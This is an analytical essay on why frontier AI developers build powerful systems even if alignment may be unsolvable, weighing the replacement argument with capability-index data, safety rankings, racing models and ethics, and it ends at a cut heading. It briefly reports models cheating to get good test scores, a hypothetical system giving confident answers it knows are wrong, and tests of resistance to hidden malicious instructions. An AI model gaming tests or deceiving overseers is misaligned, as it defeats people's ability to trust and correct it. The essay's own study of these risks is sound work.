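# Reasons for building frontier AI that do not depend on alignment being solvable

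## What reasons are given for building frontier AI, and which need alignment to be solvable?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Examples include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Several founders and employees of these companies believe the technology could end in catastrophe but build it anyway. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character Anthropic intends for its models, the company calls its position "peculiar" because it develops AI while thinking it may be among the most dangerous technologies in human history. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic in a November 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. In the same post, he gave a double-digit probability that what such companies are building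 will destroy the entire future of the human species.

The usual explanation for building frontier AI is that developers can make the systems safe in time. Whether they can depends on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. That last condition is the main difficulty. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares people supervising such a system to a chess novice, who will struggle to spot a grandmaster's bad moves even though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a system whose confident answers stand up to human scrutiny although the system knows, in a loose sense, that they are wrong.

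Calling alignment tractable means that developers can reach a solution with the methods, effort and time they are likely to have, not just that one exists. They must reach it before anyone builds a dangerous system.

### How hard the problem might be

Nobody knows how hard alignment is. Anthropic acknowledged this in March 2023, in its first full written case for building frontier AI. It divided the range of possible difficulty, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios and described what it would do in each.

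In the optimistic scenario, catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely because techniques that existed in 2023 are largely enough. Anthropic named two: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, and Constitutional AI, in which written principles replace many of those ratings. The main remaining dangers would be misuse, the effects of widespread automation and shifts in power between states. Anthropic thought it might turn towards helping policymakers with some of these, but conceded that its own choices would matter much less in this scenario.

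In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a plausible result of building advanced AI, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. The outcome then depends heavily on who builds it and how carefully. Anthropic saw its job as identifying the risks and finding and spreading safe ways to train powerful systems. At the easier end of this scenario, developers could make steady progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, the most promising approach would be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations.

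In the pessimistic scenario, alignment is essentially unsolvable, so very advanced AI must not be built. Anthropic said it would then provide as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from developing dangerous systems.

The company gave little more than a sentence to the near-pessimistic scenario, a variant that needs separate treatment. In this scenario, alignment may be solvable, but not as fast as capabilities are growing, so the world would have to halt development while research continued. A halt means an enforced stop by all relevant developers, not a pause by one of them. It would give researchers time to solve alignment and could end once they succeeded. In the pessimistic scenario, a halt would have no natural end, and research could at most show why.

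That gives a scale of difficulty with four points: optimistic, intermediate, near-pessimistic and pessimistic. Alignment is "very hard" at the last two.

It is difficult to tell where we are on this scale. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and concluded that it should act as though it might be in a bad scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Good behaviour in present models is therefore only weak evidence about the pessimistic end of the scale, which matters most. Our position can also shift, because it depends on how much time developers have. A problem that needs ten years of careful work is intermediate if they have ten years and near-pessimistic if they have two. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems will automate research and so speed up their own development,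 which would leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react.

### The standard defence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can inspect them and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view that the risk is fixed, and says the right choices can make it very small. He believes AI can be built safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

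This argument assumes the intermediate or optimistic scenario. If alignment is unsolvable, the comparison to dice is fair, because no choice except not building would change the odds much, including choices about training or inspection.

Google DeepMind's version is narrower and more explicit about its assumptions. Shah and colleagues describe an approach to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) while avoiding harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity. By AGI they mean a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that developers can quickly add to current training over methods with firmer theoretical guarantees that may not be ready. They assume that capabilities will grow without large jumps, so developers can test and correct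 as they go. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to future work. The defence therefore covers the next several steps in capability. Beyond those, it depends on each step leaving enough time to prepare for the next.

The benefits of AI can justify building it only if alignment works. Amodei entered the field because he expected AI to speed up medical research, but people killed by an uncontrolled system would not benefit from new cures. Carlsmith thinks that medical and economic gains do not currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, and he does not think any developer has an adequate plan for doing it safely. He has spent much of a year writing up the best plan he knows of, which relies on getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us. Someone who shares these views needs a reason other than AI's benefits to work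 at a frontier developer.

### Five reasons that start elsewhere

The best-known reason is counterfactual replacement, the argument that if a careful developer stopped, another would build much the same systems with less care. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risk, warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

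Another reason is that safety researchers need frontier models to study, since the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence.

Building frontier AI may also produce evidence of danger that could persuade governments and rival companies when a theoretical warning would not. Carlsmith values frontier companies partly because they can study and publish demonstrations of "scary model behaviors".

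Another reason given is that one developer's practices shape the industry, which Amodei calls a race to the top. He argues that rivals adopt safety methods once someone has published them, and match responsible practices that attract good staff and customers.

Another reason to build frontier AI is to gain influence over policy. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that commercial success gives it a greater impact on policy issues and industry norms, which is one reason it considers that success central to its mission.

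None of the five reasons includes the premise that alignment can be solved. The replacement reason is a comparison between developers, and it applies however hard their task is. A careful developer, in this comparison, is one more willing than its rivals to give up speed or revenue for safety, and it may still fall far short of safe. Evidence of danger is more useful the greater the danger is, and so is influence over policy if the policy is a halt. Spreading good practices helps only if some practices reduce the risk, though these could include ways of testing for danger as well as ways of removing it. The research reason comes closest to needing alignment to be solvable, because research on an unsolvable problem can at best show that it is unsolvable.

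Carlsmith restates four of these reasons more practically, as things that frontier companies are especially well placed to do. They can model good practices and push the rest of the industry to adopt them. They can do alignment research on frontier models, share the results and, when the time is right, do automated alignment research on a very large scale, with AI systems doing much of the work. They can demonstrate frightening AI behaviour, understand the technical situation in detail and explain it to the public and decision-makers. They can advocate the right regulations and pauses. His list also includes "freaking out at the right time and in the right way".

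He weighs these goods against Anthropic's part in intensifying the race, shortening the time available and deploying risky systems. He judges that the goods outweigh the harms, with less confidence than he would like. He is also wary of any story in which Anthropic takes such actions at significant, and especially crippling, cost to its business. That exception is large because the alarm that would matter most is one that leads to a halt, and a halt would threaten the revenue of whichever company raised the alarm.

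Replacement is missing from the list because it is a claim about other developers, used to explain why anyone should settle for pursuing the other goods in the middle of a race. Carlsmith holds that only the prospect of others building superintelligence regardless can justify trying to build it today. Anthropic puts the same condition on its "calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. Anthropic also admits that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure, and Carlsmith admits that such a civilization would not allow any company to try to build superintelligence given what is known now.

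### Older than Anthropic, and wider

The reasoning predates Anthropic by more than five years. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk and xAI quoted the message in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) of their suit against OpenAI in a California federal court. The fuller text in the online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reads "If it's going to happen anyway", but the complaint's quotation lacks the word "anyway".

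Musk's lawyers present the email as bait from Altman, who they say "feigned altruism" to get money and recruits. Their pleading is one side's account, and the email cannot show what Altman believed. It does show that by 2015 the replacement argument was good enough to start a conversation with Musk, a wealthy man who feared AI. Nothing in the email depends on alignment being solvable.

In his follow-up that June, Altman made safety "a first-class requirement" and gave an early form of the policy reason. He and Musk had been preparing an open letter calling for regulation, and Altman now suggested waiting until the new laboratory was under way, so that he could publish the letter as someone engaged in the work. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, discussed with the other founders the possibility that a safe AI might be harder to build than an unsafe one.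 He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but nobody in the exchange raised the question of whether to build it at all.

These founders feared Google partly because it might concentrate power. Musk wrote in 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman described Musk as worried that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". So the replacement argument can be about who will control the system as well as who will take more care over it. If nobody can control the system, only the second question remains, and it matters only if care makes a difference.

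The other developers' stated purposes rely more on benefits and on the standard defence. Shah and colleagues assume that DeepMind will build AGI and ask how to do so without severe harm, though they also hope their paper will help the industry agree on standards and so avoid a race to the bottom. Musk and xAI say in the *Second Amended Complaint* that he founded xAI to help accelerate scientific research. In a footnote they add that he made it a public benefit corporation, which must report each year on its social impact, because he sees AGI as an existential threat, but that explains the company's legal form better than the decision to build AI.

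### Three tests

Each of the five reasons includes a claim about how the world works, so the first question is whether that claim is true. Some of these claims are forecasts. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that it feared a situation in which one developer pauses for safety while rivals with weaker protections continue. It said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

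A good that comes from building frontier AI may not be a reason to build it if people who do not build could obtain the same good. Universities, governments and outside evaluators can study models that someone else has trained, if the owner gives them access. Carlsmith describes frontier companies as "uniquely and/or unusually well-positioned" to take the actions on his list. If their position is unique, giving up building means giving up the good, but if it is only unusual, the loss is smaller and one can weigh it against what building adds to the race.

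The remaining test is whether acting on the reason still leads to a good outcome if alignment fails. The answer may differ between the two hard scenarios. In the near-pessimistic scenario, a developer's research can still help if something slows or halts the field in time. In the pessimistic scenario, a reason passes this test only if acting on it makes it more likely that nobody builds the system.

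## If a careful developer stopped, who would take its place?

Anthropic warns in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Carlsmith thinks only this kind of reason could justify trying to build superintelligence, but adds that bad justifications, such as wanting to be "part of the action", can take the same form.

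The argument that a careful developer would be replaced if it stopped combines three factual claims, each of which could be true or false separately: someone else would build much the same systems, they would do it about as soon, and they would take less care. Whether replacement would excuse the developer for building is a separate moral question.

### Whether someone else would build it

People often answer this question by pointing to the number of AGI projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But we can infer little from that count about how many could afford to train a frontier model.

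Better evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. As of 1 September 2026, the index included models above 155 from eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. No model had reached that level before December 2025.

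Seven other companies are so close that one company's exit would not prevent the next generation of systems. A halt that bound all eight might prevent it, so this part of the claim holds only while there is no such halt. It is also a forecast from the table, which covers systems like today's. Superintelligence might need far more money, or an idea that only one company finds.

The rivals' plans also depend partly on what the careful developer does. Carlsmith observes that some developers profess beliefs and intentions suggesting they would continue whatever others did. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one state races, its opponent becomes more likely to race. If the same is true of companies, some of the determination a developer sees in its rivals is a response to its own.

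### How soon a rival catches up

GPT-4 led the capabilities index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after it, up to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

These figures are for individual models, not companies. In the September table, eight of the 17 handovers went from one OpenAI model to another. The lead passed between companies only nine times, and OpenAI held it for three unbroken spells of about six to seven months each.

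For replacement, though, the important interval is how long other companies took to match a level that one company had already reached. By the dates in the table, another company's model passed o1 and GPT-5 after 15 weeks each, and GPT-5.5 Pro after seven. No other company's model scored higher than OpenAI's o3 for seven months, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points after 12 weeks.

The index also gives a rough way to convert a capability gap into time. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, or one point every 3.7 weeks, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stood at 162.48 and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.71. That gap of 0.77 points is equivalent to about three weeks. The best model from any other company, Moonshot's Kimi K3, stood at 157.33, which was 5.15 points, or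 about 19 weeks, behind Claude Fable 5.

If Anthropic alone had stopped that summer, the frontier would have been set back by about three weeks, but if OpenAI had stopped too, the setback would have been more than four months. Anyone who argues that each company's exit is pointless because the other would continue overlooks this difference.

Anthropic's past contribution to the frontier looks just as small. Removing all of its models from the table, without changing anyone else's release dates, never lowers the frontier by more than 1.2 points. The pattern continued in November 2026, when the AI commentator Zvi, in *AI #195*, put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

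These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. The ranges of uncertainty for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap almost entirely, and GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead in the edition of the index that Epoch AI used in early summer. The conversion from points to weeks is also rough. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed closed ones in 2026 by an average of eight points and four months, but at 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be about seven months. The index also dates models by release, so it misses models that companies have built but not released.

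A more serious problem is that all these intervals come from a period when developers could see each other's releases. A rival that matches a new kind of model in 15 weeks may have been about to invent it, or may have learned from the release that the method worked. The data cannot distinguish these cases, and only in the first would the rival have built the model about as soon without the first company.

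### What a few weeks are worth

Developers argue that building frontier AI does little harm because a competitor would quickly replace them if they stopped. If OpenAI would have released an equally dangerous model three weeks later, Anthropic's release brought the danger forward by only three weeks.

A short lead over competitors also limits the good a careful developer can do. Suppose it reaches a dangerous capability three weeks before anyone else and withholds it. The world gains three weeks, perhaps enough to fix some software or brief a government, but not enough to solve a research problem. If the developer stopped building altogether, the delay would be about the same. So it cannot claim both that its presence does little harm because others are close behind and that getting there first does great good.

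The replacement argument is strongest when other developers could easily match a careful developer's capabilities but would be unlikely to match its care. A company that holds a large share of the frontier for years may also do good in ways that don't depend on being three weeks ahead, but the case for it then rests on those benefits rather than on its position relative to competitors.

### Whether the replacement would be less careful

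The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine companies. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

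Comparing the ranking with the capabilities index gives an idea of who would set the pace and how careful they would be. The table below converts points to weeks at 14 points a year, with Claude Fable 5 as the starting point.

| Developer | Best score, Epoch AI, 1 September 2026 | Weeks behind | Safety rank, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 0 | 1st |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 3 | 2nd |
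| Moonshot | 157.3 | 19 | no rating |
| Google DeepMind | 157.1 | 20 | 3rd |
| Alibaba | 156.4 | 23 | 5th or 6th |
| xAI | 156.2 | 24 | 7th |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 | 27 | 8th |
| Meta | 155.2 | 27 | 4th |
| Mistral | 142.5 | 74 | 9th |

OpenAI is the company best placed to replace Anthropic, and it ranks just below Anthropic for safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic and 2.28 for OpenAI on the index's four-point scale, a difference of less than half a grade. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports 0.65 for xAI, two full grades below Anthropic. The ratings therefore support the claim that xAI would be a less careful replacement, but only weakly support the same claim about OpenAI. However, xAI was about half a year behind.

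Two developers further back complicate this. Moonshot had the best model outside the top two companies, but the institute does not rate its safety. Mistral came last for safety, but it was well over a year behind and would not have determined how fast other developers moved.

The first-place company is careful only relative to its competitors, since the reviewers consider both it and the second-place company unprepared. No company scored above C- in existential safety, the area closest to the risk of losing control of a system, and panelists judged the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

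Disclosure counts towards the grades, so a company that explains itself well has an advantage over an equally careful one that does not. The Future of Life Institute also intends the index to put reputational pressure on companies, so it is not a neutral measure. Rankings also change quickly. In this edition, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A developer deciding whether to stop would need to know how careful its rivals will be when the dangerous system arrives, and this year's ranking is a poor guide to that.

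Tests of the models rank the companies differently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results from the safety company Gray Swan. One test measured how often a model cheated to get a good score instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and 4 Carbon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. These results make it hard to argue that Anthropic is safer than its nearest rival on every measure, though they cover the behaviour of today's products, not how a company would act with a system it could not control.

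### The racing model

The three parts of the claim interact, because how much care a developer takes may depend on how close its rivals are. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this mathematically in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016).

Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so if the winner chose 0.6, the probability is 40%.

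How far a team will go to win depends on its enmity, *e*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes enmity as how a firm compares a disaster with a rival's victory. In the model, winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

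Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth almost *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The runner-up will therefore undercut the leader whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader knows this and chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

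*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives a team's expected payoff in a race of *n* teams as the expected level of safety multiplied by 1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*. Every team would therefore be better off if the winner were more careful, but a team that took more care on its own would put itself at a disadvantage.

Adding teams increases the danger because it narrows the lead. When capabilities are drawn at random from the same range, the average gap between first and second is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also compared teams that knew nobody's capability, teams that knew only their own and teams that knew everyone's, and found that the danger grew as the teams knew more. A team that cannot tell how close its rivals are does not know how much safety it would have to give up to beat them.

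In this model, with full information, no single team's exit raises the average danger, which is awkward for the replacement argument. If the runner-up leaves, the leader's margin grows and it can take more precautions. If a team further back leaves, nothing changes. If the leader leaves a race of three or more, the former runner-up now leads the former third team, and because capabilities are spread evenly at random, its lead is on average the same as the old leader's.

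The replacement argument depends on some teams being more careful than others. In the model, all teams have the same preferences, so none would be more careful than another in the same position. If we gave one team low enmity and the rest high enmity, its exit could make disaster more likely. The size of the effect would depend on how much the teams differed, and judging by the ratings above, the two leading companies do not seem to differ much.

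The model leaves out other things that matter. It has a single race with one winner, so no team can learn from a near miss or catch up later. No government intervenes, and one team's safety research does not help the others. Full safety also removes all risk in the model, which amounts to assuming that a team can solve alignment if it goes slowly enough. That assumption fails in the pessimistic scenario, where the number of teams matters only because each might build the system.

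### Newer work on racing

Recent models relax some of these assumptions, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) show that when a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of disaster. In their model, the firms race forever if the risk is low and do not race at all if it is high.

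They also find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information is dangerous, because they consider a single race, in which knowing that a rival is close gives a developer a reason to cut corners. Firms that hope to keep restraining each other, however, need to see whether the other is honoring the arrangement.

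*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure on a firm to race into three parts: the firm's preference for earlier gains, the danger that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Its contribution is to estimate the size of each. Whether a rival would replace a developer that stopped matters most for the contest. Even if no rival could take the prize, a firm might still move too fast because others bear much of the danger.

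*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their unsafe choices depended not only on their willingness to take risks but also on early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. People playing a short game differ greatly from companies spending billions, so we cannot infer from this how Google DeepMind would behave. The experiment does suggest that carelessness is partly a result of a developer's position in the race. A careful developer that moves ahead may therefore cause some of the carelessness in its rivals that it cites as its reason for staying in the race.

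### The charge that careful developers sped up the race

OpenAI's founders feared what Google might do with advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company more focused on safety. Both groups worried about another company leading AI development, but their own companies have mostly led it, as measured by the capabilities index. Of the 17 models that led the index after GPT-4, 12 came from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Google has held the lead for about six weeks in total since March 2023.

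They did this partly through research. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in accelerating capabilities, citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models at OpenAI. In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". They found that a language model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its size, data and computing power increase. Any company with enough money could now estimate what it would gain from a larger model. OpenAI's reasoning models had a similar effect in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before these models and 14 afterwards. A little over four months after the first of them was released, DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than it had.

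A developer's effects on investment and rivalry are harder to measure. Successful products from safety-minded developers helped persuade investors that frontier AI was worth funding, and some of that money went to their competitors. OpenAI also joined Google in the race, followed by Anthropic and later by xAI, which OpenAI co-founder Musk started. In the racing model, extra teams narrow the lead and so reduce safety.

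For the early period, the capabilities index gives little support to defenders' reply that other companies would have discovered the same things. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model in the table from outside OpenAI and Anthropic to match GPT-4. It did so in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 had shown what was possible. In 2025 the equivalent wait after o1 or GPT-5 was about 15 weeks. Replacement has become much faster, partly because rivals could learn from what the leaders released. Safety-minded developers may therefore be easier to replace now because of their own earlier work.

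Another reply is that Anthropic held back when it could have pushed ahead. In its 2023 *Core views on AI safety*, the company said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public. OpenAI released a similar product, ChatGPT, that November, so Anthropic's restraint gained little time. This is a small test, but it supports most of the claim that another developer would take the place of one that stopped. The replacement, however, was a company whose founders had also made safety a requirement.

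Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, and thinks its reluctance was genuine but did not last. He also reports some evidence that early investors came away believing Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier, which would conflict with its present policy. If Anthropic did make and break such a commitment, he sees that as a reason to trust its other safety commitments less. He still feels worse imagining today's AI landscape without Anthropic than with it, and he thinks parts of the AI safety community have worried too much about safety work speeding up capabilities. Someone could accept both of these judgements about the overall balance and still think the acceleration was large.

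### Staff, chips and customers

Carlsmith adds that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic should also imagine what its current staff would be doing instead. Deleting a company's models from a table doesn't account for where its staff would go. If Anthropic's researchers joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind, those companies would move faster, though they might also become more careful if the safety researchers went too. If the researchers started another company, there would be as many teams as before.

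The chips would also stay in use. When a company stops renting computing power, the provider can rent it to someone else. Anthropic rents from Google, which is both an investor in Anthropic and a direct competitor. Customers who pay for Claude would probably buy from another developer, and their money would help fund that developer's next model. If rivals absorbed all of this, they might close the three-week gap sooner than the trend implies, and the delay from Anthropic's exit could shrink to almost nothing.

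The result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that if a careful developer stopped, its rivals could feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, even if they gained its staff, chips and revenue. If the same resources end up in fewer firms, those firms should devote less of them to speed.

Who would take the company's place depends largely on how it leaves. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race and work only on advocacy, alignment research that it publishes, or both. That would keep many of its researchers from joining rivals, but the company would have to pay them without revenue from customers. If Anthropic were sold instead, the buyer would get its models, staff and contracts. Shareholders would have an obvious financial reason to prefer a sale, and according to Zvi the company was due to offer its shares to the public in November 2026.

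## Does "someone else will build it" justify building it?

Suppose the facts are as a careful developer describes them: if it stopped, a rival would build much the same systems about as soon and with less care. That alone does not show that the developer may build them. In full, the argument runs:

1. Someone will build the system whether or not I do.
2. The result will be less bad if I build it.
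3. Only the result matters in deciding what I may do.
4. Therefore I may build it.

People often rely on a weaker version of the second premise, that the result will be no worse if they do it. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, used the stronger version in October 2016 to defend selling arms to Saudi Arabia. He told Parliament that other Western countries would happily fill the gap with far fewer scruples (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*).

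### George the chemist

The best-known philosophical example comes from Bernard Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that he is not keen on them either, but the work will continue whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously.

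Utilitarianism is the view that acts should be judged by the total wellbeing they produce. On this view, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Most forms of consequentialism, the broader view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, imply the same.

George's choice is easier to justify than a developer's, though. He does good by working half-heartedly, whereas a company that stays within a few weeks of the frontier has to work as hard as its rivals. The laboratory also has only one vacancy, so George keeps the keener chemist out by taking it, but Anthropic did not keep OpenAI out by starting to build.

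The effect of a careful developer on total risk depends on whether it replaces a rival or builds alongside one. Suppose, hypothetically, that the rival's system carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and the careful developer's carries 25%. If only one of them can build, the risk is five percentage points lower when the careful developer does. If both build and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 47.5%. The careful developer would then reduce the total risk only if its presence lowered the rival's risk from 30% to below about 6.7%.

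Assuming that the two risks are independent overstates the total, because a flaw in methods that both companies use could cause both systems to fail. If the careful developer's system would fail only in cases where the rival's would too, the total stays at 30%, and any improvement in the rival's safety lowers it. Either way, being more careful than the rival does not by itself reduce the total risk. The careful developer also has to change what the rival does, or reach the dangerous system first and use its lead to prevent the rival's catastrophe. The replacement argument therefore depends on the other reasons for building frontier AI, such as spreading safer practices.

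Jonathan Glover, a philosopher with consequentialist sympathies, examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He began with harms too small to notice, imagining 100 armed bandits who arrive as 100 villagers sit down to lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer on a team of a thousand cannot dismiss their part in a dangerous model as too small to count.

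George's case differs from the bandits' because someone else will do his work if he refuses, whereas a bandit who stays at home leaves 100 beans uneaten. When someone else would do all of the harm anyway, a consequentialist has no objection to the act itself. Glover advised looking harder at its side effects, including what he called spirals, in which one person's participation makes others more willing to join in. These effects could be large for an AI developer, whose success attracts investors and rivals and makes the work look respectable to researchers who had doubts.

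### Objections that do not depend on the outcome

Williams rejected the premise that only the result matters. Under utilitarianism, George is as responsible for what the keener chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams called this negative responsibility, and thought it ignored the basic idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, but under utilitarianism he must set that commitment aside whenever other people's plans mean that keeping it would lead to a worse result. Williams saw this as an attack on George's integrity.

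This objection does not apply equally to everyone at a frontier developer. A researcher who is committed above all to making AI safe may be acting on that commitment by working at Anthropic. George is more like someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence but helps to build it.

Williams also thought consequences can outweigh integrity. In his companion example, soldiers will shoot 20 captives unless a visitor named Jim shoots one, in which case the other 19 go free. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. If building frontier AI would cut the risk of human extinction by several percentage points, far more would be at stake than in Jim's case, and integrity would be a weak reason to refuse.

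Another objection is that people who join in a wrong share the blame for it, even if it would have happened without them. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the energy company Enron's losses, said the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused. Falk and colleagues report that he added that this was no more an excuse than it would be for murder. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman made a noticeable difference. He holds each airman accountable as a willing participant in what they did together.

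Complicity requires that the shared project be wrong and that the participant further it. A careful developer would say that it is making a dangerous project less dangerous. That depends on whether its work restrains the project more than it advances it, so judging complicity still requires judging outcomes. Carlsmith discusses the same problem for employees. He says that, as a first approximation, someone who joins an institution strengthens whatever it is doing, good or bad, but that their particular work can outweigh this. He believes some safety-focused people are right to work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to do more harm than good.

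I think the objection from consent is harder to answer. Almost nobody outside these companies has agreed to the risk. Carlsmith thinks no private company, including Anthropic, should be in a position to impose it on everyone alive. A more reckless rival may be a reason to prefer the careful developer, but that developer still needs permission, just as a better surgeon still needs the patient's consent.

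Defenders can reply that people would consent if they understood the alternative. Perhaps they would, but then a company that profits from the answer is deciding what billions of people would say. A public authority could remedy this by deciding whether anyone may build such systems and on what terms. Carlsmith supports restraint that binds every developer, but does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone in the meantime.

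### How people use the excuse

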